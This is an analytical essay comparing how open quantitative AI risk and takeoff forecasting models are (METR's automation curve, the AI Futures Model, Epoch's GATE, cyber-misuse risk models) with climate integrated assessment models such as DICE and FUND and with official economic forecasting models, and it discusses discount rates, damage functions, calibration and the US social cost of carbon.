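# Transparency in quantitative AI risk models: lessons from climate economics and central banking

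## The models and what it means to open them

Quantitative AI risk models are sets of equations that turn assumptions about artificial intelligence into estimates, such as the year when AI will do nearly all AI research or the damage that hackers with AI tools will cause in a year. People already base policy proposals on these estimates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used such a model, among other methods, to update their forecasts for AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete. They moved the forecasts to 2027 and urged an industry-wide pause in frontier development.

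Anyone who has to act on such a forecast has reason to want to know how the model works. Transparency here means giving outsiders enough information to understand a model, repeat its results and dispute its assumptions. Economists who model climate change have argued for decades about how to do this, and so have the treasuries and central banks that forecast national economies.

### Three families of models

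Climate economists work with integrated assessment models, which join an economy to another system, such as the climate, so that each affects the other. The Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), the modellers' association, says in *The common Integrated Assessment Model (IAM) documentation* that the models are meant to provide useful information for decisions, even under large uncertainty. Modellers feed in population, income, the cost of technologies such as power plants, and a discount rate, which sets how much less a future cost or benefit counts than a present one. The models produce paths for energy use, emissions and costs over the century, and a small climate model then converts the emissions into warming. Some of these models also contain a damage function, the equation that turns warming into lost output. The economist Robert Pindyck has dismissed this function as made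 up.

The most prominent user is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments but does none of its own. A dozen modelling teams submitted more than 400 scenarios for its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming (Skea, Shukla and colleagues, 2021, *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*). Jim Skea, then co-chair of the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions, estimated that the models accounted for no more than 6% of the group's latest report, but about a quarter of its summary for policymakers and most of the press coverage (cited in Robertson, 2025, *Blurred boundaries at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*).

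Treasuries and central banks use models of a whole national economy. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's independent fiscal watchdog, runs a model that the Treasury first built in 1970. Its staff enter the national accounts, assumptions about variables that the model does not explain, and their own judgements. Twice a year they produce a five-year forecast of the economy and the public finances, which the government uses in its decisions because the Treasury makes no forecast of its own. Correa-Jimenez, Davies and Siddique (2024), in *Macroeconomic modelling*, count 627 variables in the model but only 34 equations that describe how people and firms behave. Another 213 are accounting identities, and the largest group, 378, consists of technical relationships and variables whose values come from outside the model. At the time of their review, the Bank of England's main model,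 which informed the committee that sets interest rates, covered 15 variables and was used alongside about 50 other models.

AI risk models are a looser group. Takeoff models estimate how fast AI capability grows once AI speeds up its own development. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from growth in computing power and research staff, and from AI's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The model produces a spread of dates for milestones, such as an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. Compute models project effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) links such a projection to a model of the economy, and Epoch calls the result an integrated assessment model.

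Catastrophic-risk models estimate the probability and size of large-scale harm from AI by breaking it into steps. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a general method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, they estimate a range for yearly damage in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each launches in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. They take the inputs from threat reports, past cases, AI's scores on hacking tests and expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting numerical estimates from specialists. Murray and colleagues hope that security teams, AI companies and regulators will use such models, though they advise against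 basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) draws precedents from five older industries, including nuclear power, where such estimates are routine.

### A small model

METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, has published a takeoff model small enough to take apart by hand. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Model. At its centre is a curve that links effective compute, E, to f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

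f / (1 − f) = (E / H)^v

H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how readily more compute turns into more automation. Suppose AI does half the tasks today. To get to 99%, the left side has to rise from 1 to 99, so E has to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). METR puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. At the low end E must grow about a thousandfold, and at the high end about 240-millionfold. METR's figures for early 2026 have effective compute growing 13-fold a year, 2.6-fold from more computing power and fivefold from better software. If that pace held, the wait would be 2.7 years in one case and 7.5 in the other. (METR's full model lets the pace vary: automation speeds up research, software gains get harder to find, and growth in computing power slows after 2029.)

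The 13 and the 1/v are parameters, numbers that a model takes as given. The shape of the curve is a structural assumption, a choice about the form of a model's equations. On METR's curve, f approaches 100% but never reaches it. The AI Futures Project uses a similar curve for coding but lets it level off at 105%, so coding is fully automated at some finite level of compute. No value of v will turn the first curve into the second, so a reader who examined only the parameters would miss the difference.

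Calibration means choosing parameters so that a model agrees with observations. Calibrating this one would require measuring how much AI research AI already does. METR guesses 25–50% for January 2026. If the true figure was 25%, the wait until AI does 99% grows by about eight months at the fast end and by nearly two years at the slow end. Controlled trials with programmers and transcripts of real use could narrow this down, but for now METR calls its values "basically educated guesses". Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* likewise lists calibration against real-world data as work still to do on GATE.

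A scenario works out what would happen under a given assumption, whether or not that assumption is likely. For example, if the supply of computing power froze tomorrow while software kept improving fivefold a year, the wait would be about 4 to 12 years. A forecast adds a claim about what will happen. METR's median date of 2032 is a forecast, produced by Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with parameters drawn at random from stated ranges. The pathways that climate modellers send to the IPCC are scenarios, while the OBR's five-year figures are forecasts.

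### Layers, and who needs them

Skea and colleagues divide a model into five layers, each of which a team can open or keep closed. The table compares these layers with METR's small model.

| Layer | In a climate-economy model | In METR's small model |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Which sectors the model covers, how they connect, whether its agents foresee the future | Research output depends on human labour and computing power; as AI takes over tasks, people crowd into the rest |
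| Input assumptions | Population, income, discount rate, the cost of each technology | Eight entries, most of them ranges |
| Equations | The mathematics that joins the sectors | One equation for software progress, one for the automated share |
| Code | The program that solves the equations | One notebook |
| Modelling strategy | How the team uses the model, such as which target it must hit | Deliberately conservative choices, with 99% automation as the milestone |

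Climate modellers had opened these layers unevenly by 2021. Most teams described their structure and equations in public, but few released code that a third party could run, and lists of input assumptions were patchy. Modelling strategy is the easiest layer to overlook because it may not appear in any equation. For example, many climate teams cap total carbon dioxide emissions over the century as a stand-in for a temperature limit. Models with this cap usually let warming pass the target around mid-century and come back down by 2100. Modellers know this well, but a minister who reads "consistent with 1.5°C" may not realise that warming could exceed 1.5°C for decades first.

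Robertson objects to the scheme first because a model's structure, equations and code are nearly the same thing in three notations, so openness about one is worth little without the others. His more serious objection is that Skea and colleagues conflate the openness of a model with the openness of a scenario. A team can publish all its code and still withhold the inputs behind the runs that the IPCC cites. Neither side is neutral. Skea and his co-authors led or staffed the IPCC group whose practice they describe, and three of the four held IAMC posts that Robertson says they did not declare. Robertson himself accuses the IPCC of breaking its contract with society. His distinction still holds, because a reader could learn nothing about 2032 from METR's notebook without the eight entries.

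Different readers need different amounts of this detail, and Skea and colleagues make "transparency for whom" a key issue. A modeller wants everything, down to the distribution each parameter is drawn from. They say decision makers care more about the broad design, the key assumptions and the modelling practices that shape the answer. For METR's model, a minister could make do with knowing that the plausible range for 1/v moves the date by years and that nobody has measured 1/v. Giving that minister the notebook would satisfy a disclosure rule but convey almost nothing. One test Skea and colleagues propose for their reforms is whether policymakers show that they understand the main methodological choices when they question researchers.

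Citizens are harder to serve because few will ever run a model. Correa-Jimenez and colleagues found that even academics and specialist journalists generally cannot engage meaningfully with Britain's official models, and they recommend simpler interfaces. The AI Futures Project already has one, a website where visitors can replace its guesses with their own. That helps the curious, but citizens also have an interest in knowing who picked the numbers, whether anyone without a stake has checked them, and which of them are moral choices, none of which a slider shows. The standard example of a moral choice is the discount rate, which determines how much a loss to people in 2100 counts today. Expertise in energy systems gives nobody special authority to decide that.

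### Readable, runnable, reproducible, correct

People arguing about openness often conflate four things: being able to read a model, run it, reproduce its published result, and know that it is right.

The Federal Reserve made its FRB/US model of the American economy much easier to read in 2014 by putting expanded documentation, equations, coefficients and data on its website (Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider, 2014, *The FRB/US Model*). Running a model can also require specific software or training. The OBR publishes its code, most recently in October 2025, but users need the program EViews to solve the model. The Fed now also supplies a Python version of FRB/US. Outsiders need considerable training before they can do anything useful with some open climate models.

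A person who gets that far may still not reproduce the official number. The Federal Reserve's *FRB/US in Python* comes with a dataset that extends past values mechanically into the future, and the Fed warns that these paths are not forecasts by the model, its staff or the committee that sets interest rates. The OBR says that two forecasters with exactly the same model could produce very different forecasts because their judgements differ. AI forecasters also change a model's results by hand, which is called a judgemental adjustment. With Eli Lifland's parameters, the AI Futures Project's model gave a median of late 2030 for full automation of coding, but Lifland's own forecast was mid-2032 because he expected unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He published the size of the adjustment and his reasons, so readers can see how he got from one date to the other.

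Reproducing a result shows only that the equations and inputs produce it. The AI Futures Model was public and adjustable when Lifland and colleagues updated their forecasts in August 2026. Even the most aggressive of their distributions gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by 1.7 times or more in November. That November, they concluded from a new METR report that the speed-up was about 1.7 times. That estimate has wide error, and an event given a 4% chance can occur even if the model is sound, but they took this as a sign that their model was wrong. They searched its parameters and structure for the fault and reached no firm conclusion.

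### Why outcomes come too late

The OBR, an official economic forecaster, publishes forecasts twice a year that can be checked against later data. A climate-economy model that runs to 2100 cannot be checked this way during its builders' careers, and Skea and colleagues accept that such models cannot be validated against real-world outcomes. Outsiders can check whether a model's results can be repeated and whether its structure is open to inspection.

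The short horizons of takeoff models help less with testing them than one would expect. The usual substitute for waiting is a backcast, which runs a model on past dates to see whether it reproduces what happened. METR thinks this is probably not feasible for its model, because automation is the main effect in the model and AI automated very little AI research before 2025. The other option is to watch the next year or two. If the fast and slow versions of the small model both start at 50%, the fast one reaches 85% after a year and the slow one reaches 65%. That 20-point gap is smaller than METR's 25-point uncertainty about the starting share alone. By then, if the fast version is correct, 99% is less than two years away.

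Partial checks are still worth making. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario they had helped to write. They put progress on its quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. The November estimate, made nine months after the first grading, put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the same scenario. Both can be right because they measure different things, but relying on only one would have led to opposite conclusions about whether to hurry, depending on which one was used.

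There is even less data for checking models of catastrophic harm. Murray and colleagues note how little data exists on damage that anyone can trace to AI. Biological weapons are a partial exception, since the absence of recent attacks at least puts an upper bound on the risk. If the harm is large enough, nobody wants to see the event that would validate the model. Reviewers therefore have to focus mainly on the assumptions, which outsiders can examine only if they can find them.

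### Where the comparison is weak

The models differ greatly in age and staffing. The Energy Modeling Forum has been running different energy and climate models side by side since 1976, and the OBR has 45 staff. METR's model has a single named author, Thomas Kwa, who says he built it and wrote it up in about 15 hours. Disclosure practices that suit a permanent institution may be too burdensome for one researcher. AI risk models also change faster. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) named "huge weaknesses" in anchoring their model to time horizon and preferred a measure of how much AI speeds up programmers. They had released the time-horizon version in December, so a manual for it would have been out of date by August, eight months later.

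Climate models also rest partly on physics, since the step from emissions to warming relies on laws that scientists have tested independently of any economic model. Robertson stresses that the economic part of an integrated assessment model has weaker foundations and mixes value judgements with description. AI risk models resemble that economic part, because no law of nature fixes how much research an extra unit of effective compute will automate.

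AI modellers have an easier task in one respect, because their models are smaller. METR's list of inputs fits on half a page, whereas the full list for a climate model is too long for a journal to print. The IPCC conceded in the 1990s that climate models are too large for their assumptions to be tested completely.

The biggest mismatch is in access to data. The OBR builds on national accounts that a statistics office publishes, whereas the most informative data about AI research is held by the companies that do it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the source of the November estimate. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for it, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list what was missing. Lifland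 and colleagues name that assessment as the biggest influence on their move to 2027. Readers can change any parameter on their website but cannot examine most of the evidence behind the assessment.

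## How assumptions decide the results of climate-economy models

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in today's money, of the harm that one more tonne of carbon dioxide will cause. Governments use it to value climate rules. If a car standard prevents a million tonnes of emissions and the social cost is $50 a tonne, officials count $50 million as the standard's climate benefit and compare that with its costs. By 2022 the US government had used the figure in more than 60 major regulations (Rennert et al., 2022, *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*).

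The estimates come from a few integrated assessment models with published equations. Anyone who reads the equations can see that the estimates depend heavily on the damage function and the discount rate. Economists have argued publicly about both for decades and still disagree.

### One tonne through DICE

The best known of these models is DICE, which William Nordhaus of Yale first built around 1990. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes its 2023 version. To find the cost of a tonne of emissions, a modeller in effect runs DICE twice, once with an extra tonne, and compares how much people can consume in the two runs.

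DICE calculates industrial emissions by multiplying world output by the carbon dioxide released per dollar of output, then subtracting the share that climate policy prevents. The extra tonne is added to this total. The model divides it among four reservoirs that drain at different speeds, and they drain more slowly as carbon builds up in land and sea. In one comparison of carbon-cycle models that Barrage and Nordhaus cite, 30% of a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon was still in the air after a century, compared with 70% of a pulse of 5,000 billion tonnes.

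The next equations convert concentration into warming. Each doubling of carbon dioxide traps an extra 3.93 watts per square metre and eventually warms the surface by 3.0°C. Some of that warming arrives late because the deep ocean heats slowly, so a tonne emitted in 2020 still causes damage long after 2100.

Then comes the damage function. In DICE-2023 the share of world output lost at a warming of T degrees is about

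D(T) = 0.00344 × T²

Barrage and Nordhaus's damage curve puts losses at 3.1% of output at 3°C of warming and 7.0% at 4.5°C. The 3.1% is the sum of 1.6 percentage points from a survey of published studies, 1 point from a study of climate tipping points, and 0.5 points that Barrage and Nordhaus added by judgement for harms the studies leave out. The cost of emitting one tonne of CO2 depends on the slope of the curve. An extra hundredth of a degree costs about 0.007% of output at 1°C of warming and three times as much at 3°C.

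Finally, the modeller discounts each year's loss to today's value and adds up the discounted losses. Under current policies, the total for a tonne emitted in 2020 is $66.

### Two curves that agree where there is data

Nothing in physics or economics requires damage to rise with the square of temperature. Weitzman (2010), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, compared the curve in the 2008 version of DICE with a steeper one of his own. In the DICE version, the share of output that remains after warming of T degrees is

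1 / (1 + (T/20.46)²)

The steeper version adds a second term to the denominator:

1 / (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

| Warming | Output lost, DICE curve | Output lost, steeper curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1% | 1% |
| 3°C | 2% | 3% |
| 4°C | 4% | 9% |
| 5°C | 6% | 25% |
| 6°C | 8% | 50% |
| 12°C | 26% | 99% |

At 6°C the steeper curve gives six times the loss. At 1.5°C, roughly the warming so far, the two curves differ by less than 0.01% of output, which is too small to detect in a world economy where recessions and wars change output by whole percentage points. Waiting for more warming would not make it much easier to tell which curve is right, because even at 3°C the gap is only about 0.8% of output. DICE's own estimate of the loss at that temperature rose by more than that between the 2016 and 2023 versions.

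Weitzman had no data for the steep part either. He chose output losses of 50% at 6°C and 99% at 12°C, then solved for the constants that produced them. He had some reasons for those choices. In one survey, 52 experts gave answers implying that about three of five major tipping points, such as the collapse of the Greenland ice sheet, would occur at 6°C. Another study estimated that at 11–12°C more than half of today's population would live in places where heat could occasionally kill a person within about six hours. Turning such descriptions into a percentage of output is still guesswork, and he wrote that "all damage functions are made up", especially for extreme situations.

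The 2023 paper warns that Nordhaus's curve is poorly suited to warming above 4°C. But its current-policy run reaches 3.6°C in 2100 with more than three-quarters of emissions still uncontrolled, so warming in the run later passes 4°C.

The automation curves of METR and the AI Futures Project pose the same problem because they can lie close together while AI does only a small share of research.

### How extreme outcomes take over

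How much the steep part matters depends on how likely the world is to reach it. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman set three probability distributions for it to have the same median, 3°C, and the same 15% chance of 4.5°C or more. They differ in their tails, meaning how fast the probabilities shrink as the temperature rises. The chance of 6°C or more is 1.9% under the thin-tailed distribution and 6.4% under the fat-tailed one. The chance of 10°C or more is less than one in a million under the thin-tailed distribution and 1.4% under the fat-tailed one.

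He then combined the middle distribution with each damage curve, assuming that greenhouse gases settle at 750 parts per million, a level that was considered acceptable in some models of the time. The chance of losing more than half of output was about 19% with the steeper curve and about 0.1% with the DICE curve. Both calculations use the same climate science, but a minister who saw only the second result would see little reason to discuss catastrophe.

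Weitzman concluded that the main reason to cut emissions is insurance against disaster. In theory, a fat tail can even make the expected loss infinite, which would justify giving up nearly all of today's output to prevent it. But Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, points out that a fat tail doesn't by itself make emission cuts very valuable. The expected loss is infinite only if the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach destitution. If the modeller caps that value, the expected loss is finite, and a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. The case for insurance still holds, but its strength now also depends on the cap, which nobody can measure.

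### Discounting

Climate policy costs money now and prevents damage mostly decades from now, so the discount rate has an enormous effect. Economists usually derive it from the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and ρ is pure time preference, which is how much less people's welfare counts merely because they live later. η is how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If people in 2100 consume twice as much as people today, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when η is 1 and a quarter as much when η is 2.

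Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government in 2006, set ρ at 0.1% and η at 1. With growth of 1.3%, his discount rate was 1.4%. In 2008, Nordhaus used 1.5% for ρ and 2 for η, and with growth of 2% his rate was 5.5%. At Stern's rate, $1,000 of damage in 100 years is worth about $249 today. At 3% it is worth $52, and at Nordhaus's rate about $5.

The table sets the same arithmetic beside the social cost of carbon that Barrage and Nordhaus obtained by running DICE-2023 at different constant rates.

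| Discount rate | Value today of $1,000 of damage in 100 years | Cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $370 | $485 |
| 2% | $138 | $176 |
| 3% | $52 | $87 |
| 4% | $20 | $49 |
| 5% | $8 | $32 |

The cost of a tonne varies 15-fold across the table. By comparison, tripling the damage at 3°C to 9% of output, a figure from a rival survey of the literature, raises the DICE estimate to $124. Changing either the discount rate or the damage estimate can reverse the policy advice. On the standard assumptions, the model's best path reaches 2.6°C of warming in 2100. With a 2% discount rate or the tripled damage, holding warming to 2°C passes the model's cost-benefit test.

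Stern argued on ethical grounds that a child born in 2100 matters as much as one born today, so ρ should be close to zero. Nordhaus wanted a discount rate that matched what investors actually earn. If other investments return 5%, a government that puts its money into emission cuts returning 1.4% leaves future people poorer than if it had chosen those other investments.

The well-known dispute over ρ accounts for only about a third of the gap between 1.4% and 5.5%, and η and g account for the rest. Part of this disagreement is factual, because g is a forecast. But ρ is a judgement about what people owe to later generations, and η is partly one too, because it also expresses how much inequality between rich and poor generations matters. Market data shows how people trade off their own present against their own future, but applying the same rate to people not yet born is a further step. Pindyck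 imagines John, who saves for the education of grandchildren he does not yet have, and Jane, who spends everything on sports cars and wine. Many people would call John more ethical, but economics provides no way to determine whether they are right.

Basing the discount rate on market returns also involves guesswork. Barrage and Nordhaus now start from a 2% return on safe assets and add half of a 5% risk premium, which gives 4.5% in the near term. They add half because that is their estimate of how closely the returns on climate investments follow the wider economy, though they concede that there is little evidence for it. The rate would be 2% if those returns were unrelated to the economy and 7% if they moved in step with it.

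### Pindyck's case against the models

Pindyck concluded in 2013 that integrated assessment models are "close to useless" for policy analysis. He repeated the criticism more sharply in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015), an early version of an article published in 2017. Some premises of his argument are stronger than others.

He first argues that the inputs are arbitrary. Nordhaus had estimated a social cost of carbon of about $11 a tonne, while Stern's assumptions implied more than $200, mainly because they used different discount rates. A modeller who already favours strict or lax policy can therefore pick inputs to match. The range in the DICE table supports his point. "Arbitrary" is too strong for an input like economic growth, which has a long record, but it is fair for ρ, where people can reasonably choose anything from zero to a few percent.

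He next criticises the models' assumptions about climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. Warming triggers feedbacks, such as extra water vapour, that cause more warming. If a doubling would warm the planet by λ₀ without feedbacks, the total warming is λ₀/(1 − f), where f is the strength of the feedbacks. With λ₀ at 1.2°C, an f of 0.6 gives 3°C and an f of 0.8 gives 6°C, so a modest error in f becomes a large error in temperature. This part of his argument has weakened since he wrote, because the IPCC narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity to 2.5–4°C in 2021.

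He is harshest about the damage function, for which he finds neither theory nor data. Modellers choose parameters that give small losses at 2–4°C of warming because that is the common view, which itself comes partly from the models. Nordhaus, for example, supported his curve with an IPCC range for losses of 1–5% of output at 4°C, which the IPCC had taken from a survey of such models. *New science of climate change impacts on agriculture implies higher social cost of carbon* (Moore, Baldos and colleagues, 2017) similarly complains that most damage functions then in use were undocumented, circular or based on old research.

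Pindyck also questions the form of the equation. DICE subtracts a share of each year's output but does not change underlying productivity growth. If warming slows growth instead, the losses compound, and growth that is 0.1 percentage points lower each year leaves output about 9% lower after a century. He cites a study of 136 countries over 50 years that found an effect on growth, though a prominent later estimate of long-run losses, by Kotz and colleagues, was retracted. Economists have gathered far more data since 2013 but have not settled the question. *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* (Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, 2026) uses temperature and growth data from 1,659 regions and finds that allowing for seasonal differences in warming raises the estimated mid-century damage by about 16%.

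He also argues that we can learn nothing about catastrophe from the models, because modellers fit their curves to small losses at low temperatures. He thinks catastrophe should drive climate policy. The two curves above support his first claim. Whether catastrophe should drive policy depends again on the discount rate, and he accepts that at a very low rate ordinary damage would be enough to produce a high social cost of carbon.

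Pindyck's last premise is that the models create an illusion of precision. He recalls *The Limits to Growth*, the 1970s study that predicted economic decline as resources ran out. The study ignored how rising prices lead people to find substitutes, but people trusted its assumptions because they were part of a computer model. Modellers can address this objection by changing how they present their results. A single official price is more likely to give a false impression of certainty than a table of results for five discount rates. A US government working group published a central figure of $21 a tonne in 2010 and raised it to $33 in 2013. The group used a 3% discount rate that, by Pindyck's account, its members could all accept but never claimed was correct.

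### The defence, and a simpler method

The 2015 paper was part of a symposium in which the economists John Weyant, Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock took a more favorable view of the models. Pindyck sets out the arguments for using the models before answering them. One is that economists use flawed models all the time. Another is that modelers can assign probability distributions to uncertain parameters, though he thinks we learn nothing from this when the equation itself is a guess. A third is that policymakers need some number, and if they drop the models they will fall back on experts, whose mental models nobody can inspect.

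Weyant's best reply is that the models are elaborate "if–then" statements, so a reader can trace a conclusion back to its assumptions. Pindyck partly agrees, since he praises the early versions of DICE as teaching devices. Barrage and Nordhaus likewise defend simple models because they show trade-offs clearly, and they find that different models give similar estimates when they use the same discount rate. Pindyck would take that as proof that the model is a distraction, but it can equally be read in the models' favour, because people had to build and compare them to learn that the discount rate mattered so much more than the choice of model. The if–then defence works well for the DICE table, but not for an official price quoted without its assumptions.

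Pindyck's own method starts by asking experts how likely catastrophes of different sizes are. In his example, 50 years from now there is a 20% chance that output is 10% lower, a 10% chance that it is 30% lower and a 5% chance that it is 50% lower. The benefit of preventing these losses, B, is their discounted expected value. The experts then estimate the total emission cuts, ΔE, needed to rule out these outcomes, and the social cost of carbon is B/ΔE.

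The expected loss in his example is 2 + 3 + 2.5, or 7.5% of output in year 50. Discounted to today, that is 3.7% at Stern's rate and 0.5% at Nordhaus's, a sevenfold difference even if the experts agree on everything else. The difference would grow if the losses lasted beyond that year. He admits that the result depends on the discount rate and suggests using several.

ΔE is a bigger problem. To estimate how many tonnes of emissions cuts would rule out a 50% loss, an expert needs some view of how emissions cause warming and how warming causes loss, which the models were meant to provide. Pindyck also expects experts to agree more readily about catastrophes than about the details of a model. He offers no evidence for this, and the tail, where catastrophes lie, is where Weitzman's distributions diverged. The real advantage of Pindyck's method is its simplicity. A reader can double the 5% and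 see that the expected loss rises from 7.5% to 10%, without learning any software.

### Rerunning a public model

Critics of climate regulation have used the same openness to produce lower estimates of the social cost of carbon. FUND is one of the three models behind the US estimates. Unlike DICE, it lets some farming regions gain from carbon dioxide, which helps plants grow, so its estimate can fall below zero. FUND's farm equations were also central to a dispute over a possible coding error. In *Climate sensitivity, agricultural productivity and the social cost of carbon in FUND*, Dayaratna, McKitrick and Michaels (2020) reran the model with two changes. Dayaratna worked at the Heritage Foundation and Michaels at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, both think tanks that oppose federal climate regulation.

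They first replaced the government's distribution for climate sensitivity, which had a median of 3.0°C, with one based on historical temperature records, which had a best estimate of 1.5°C. At a 3% discount rate, the average cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 fell from $19.33 to $1.61. They then made the benefit of carbon dioxide to crops 30% larger, citing field experiments and satellite data on plant growth. The cost fell to −$2.74, which would mean that an extra tonne has a small net benefit. The crop change alone would have left the cost at $14.75, so most of the fall came from climate sensitivity.

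The argument reached Congress. In testimony to the House science committee, Michaels called the federal figure outdated because it used too high a climate sensitivity. He told the House Natural Resources Committee that a social cost near zero would remove the justification for any federal action to reduce carbon dioxide. The 2020 article is among the documents of a House hearing on 2 April 2025.

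Meyer (2022) disputed five of the article's propositions, including the low climate sensitivity and the extra benefit to crops. He recommended a newer estimate of climate sensitivity, with a best value of 2.2°C, and no increase in the crop benefit. He also cited Moore and colleagues, who had found that newer evidence on farming raises the social cost. Meyer did not run FUND himself. Dayaratna and McKitrick (2023), who had co-written the article, ran it with his choices in their *Reply to comment*, using the 5% discount rate he had favoured. They obtained a median cost of $3.39 for a tonne emitted in 2050 and concluded that nothing important had changed.

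Their own table undermines that conclusion. With Meyer's climate sensitivity and no change to crops, the 2050 figure is $17.34 at a 3% discount rate and $26.84 at 2.5%. At a climate sensitivity of 2.2°C, moving the discount rate from 5% to 2.5% multiplies the cost by eight, although the original article had claimed that the rate hardly mattered once climate sensitivity was low.

Openness let each side identify the exact input it rejected, and a reader can check the reply's claims against its table. It could not establish which climate sensitivity was right, because that evidence comes from climate science, not from FUND. A member of Congress who heard only "near zero" would have learned almost nothing about the reasons for that result.

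### The social cost of carbon in US policy

The Biden administration's figure was $190 a tonne, which the Environmental Protection Agency calculated with a 2% discount rate. DICE-2023 gives a similar $176 at that rate. The Trump administration withdrew the $190 figure. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark 2025), a White House memo of 5 May 2025, told agencies that the government no longer keeps a uniform estimate and that they will need to put a dollar value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. It told them to do the minimum where a statute requires them to consider emissions, and to follow budget guidance from 2003 for any remaining estimates. That guidance includes a discount rate of 7%, at which $1,000 of damage in 100 years is worth about $1 today.

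Clark justifies this by citing uncertainty. Several of the uncertainties he lists are similar to Pindyck's: future economic growth, the link between climate and the economy, and the right discount rate. But Clark also questions whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, which Pindyck does not, and the two draw opposite conclusions. Pindyck wrote that ignorance was no reason to wait, compared emission cuts to insurance, and saw a case for a carbon tax with the official figure as a starting point. An agency that leaves climate damage out of a cost-benefit total in effect values it at zero, which is a far more specific estimate than the uncertainty supports. Friedman reported that Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped create the federal figure, objected that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

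On 12 February 2026 President Trump announced the end of climate standards for all vehicles, along with the scientific finding that supported them, and said this would save Americans $1.3 trillion. According to Bloomberg's *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs* (2026), the administration's own analyses estimate that the repeal will cost from hundreds of billions of dollars to more than $1.4 trillion.

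Some states still use the social cost of carbon. By 2017, rulings in California, New York and Minnesota required it in some decisions. In October 2026, *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* (Pope, 2026) reported that the governor of Virginia had included the social cost of carbon in a new energy plan.

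## How AI takeoff and compute models reach their forecasts

Like DICE, takeoff models work as a chain of steps. Money buys computing power, more computing power makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does a larger share of the work. The equation that connects effective compute to the share of work AI can do corresponds to DICE's damage function. Forecasters need this equation mostly for systems far more capable than today's, and there are no data on those systems because they don't exist yet.

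### Davidson's takeoff model

GATE and the AI Futures Model both build on a model that Tom Davidson published in 2023, when he was at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Earlier forecasters had compared computers with the human brain. According to the AI Futures Project, Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI would match people by 2010, based on how many operations the brain performs. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much effective compute it would take to train something like a brain, and her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

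Davidson kept this kind of estimate as the endpoint, at about 10^36 operations, and added a feedback loop. He split research on AI software and chips into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating all. In his model, research speeds up as AI takes over tasks, so effective compute grows faster and AI can take over more tasks.

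With Davidson's own inputs, his model forecast that AI would match people in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. Updating only the inputs with newer data moves the forecast to the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier.

### From investment to output in GATE

GATE puts Davidson's loop inside a model of the world economy. Each year, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment to maximise welfare over time. The planner can invest in computing hardware, research on chips or software, or ordinary capital such as factories.

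The *GATE* paper takes its starting price for hardware from Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10^15 operations a second and costs roughly $30,000. A dollar therefore buys about 10^18 operations a year. Expanding quickly costs more because chip factories take about two years to build. With GATE's default settings, a planner who increases the hardware stock by 50% in one year pays nearly four times the list price, and one who doubles it pays ten times.

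Research then makes the hardware more productive. For software, GATE uses this equation:

growth of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

S is software efficiency, R is research spending, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. If λ is below 1, doubling the research budget less than doubles the growth rate. If φ is positive, improvements get harder to find as software gets better. Chips have an equation of the same form, but better chips help only new purchases, while better software improves every installed chip. Effective compute is the amount of usable hardware multiplied by S.

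In Epoch's GATE model, a planner divides effective compute between training AI systems and running them. Larger training runs let AI do a wider range of tasks. The compute used to run the systems provides what Epoch calls "digital workers". A system can also attempt harder tasks by using more compute on each one as it runs. At GATE's default settings, the maximum extra compute per task has the same effect as increasing training compute about 300-fold.

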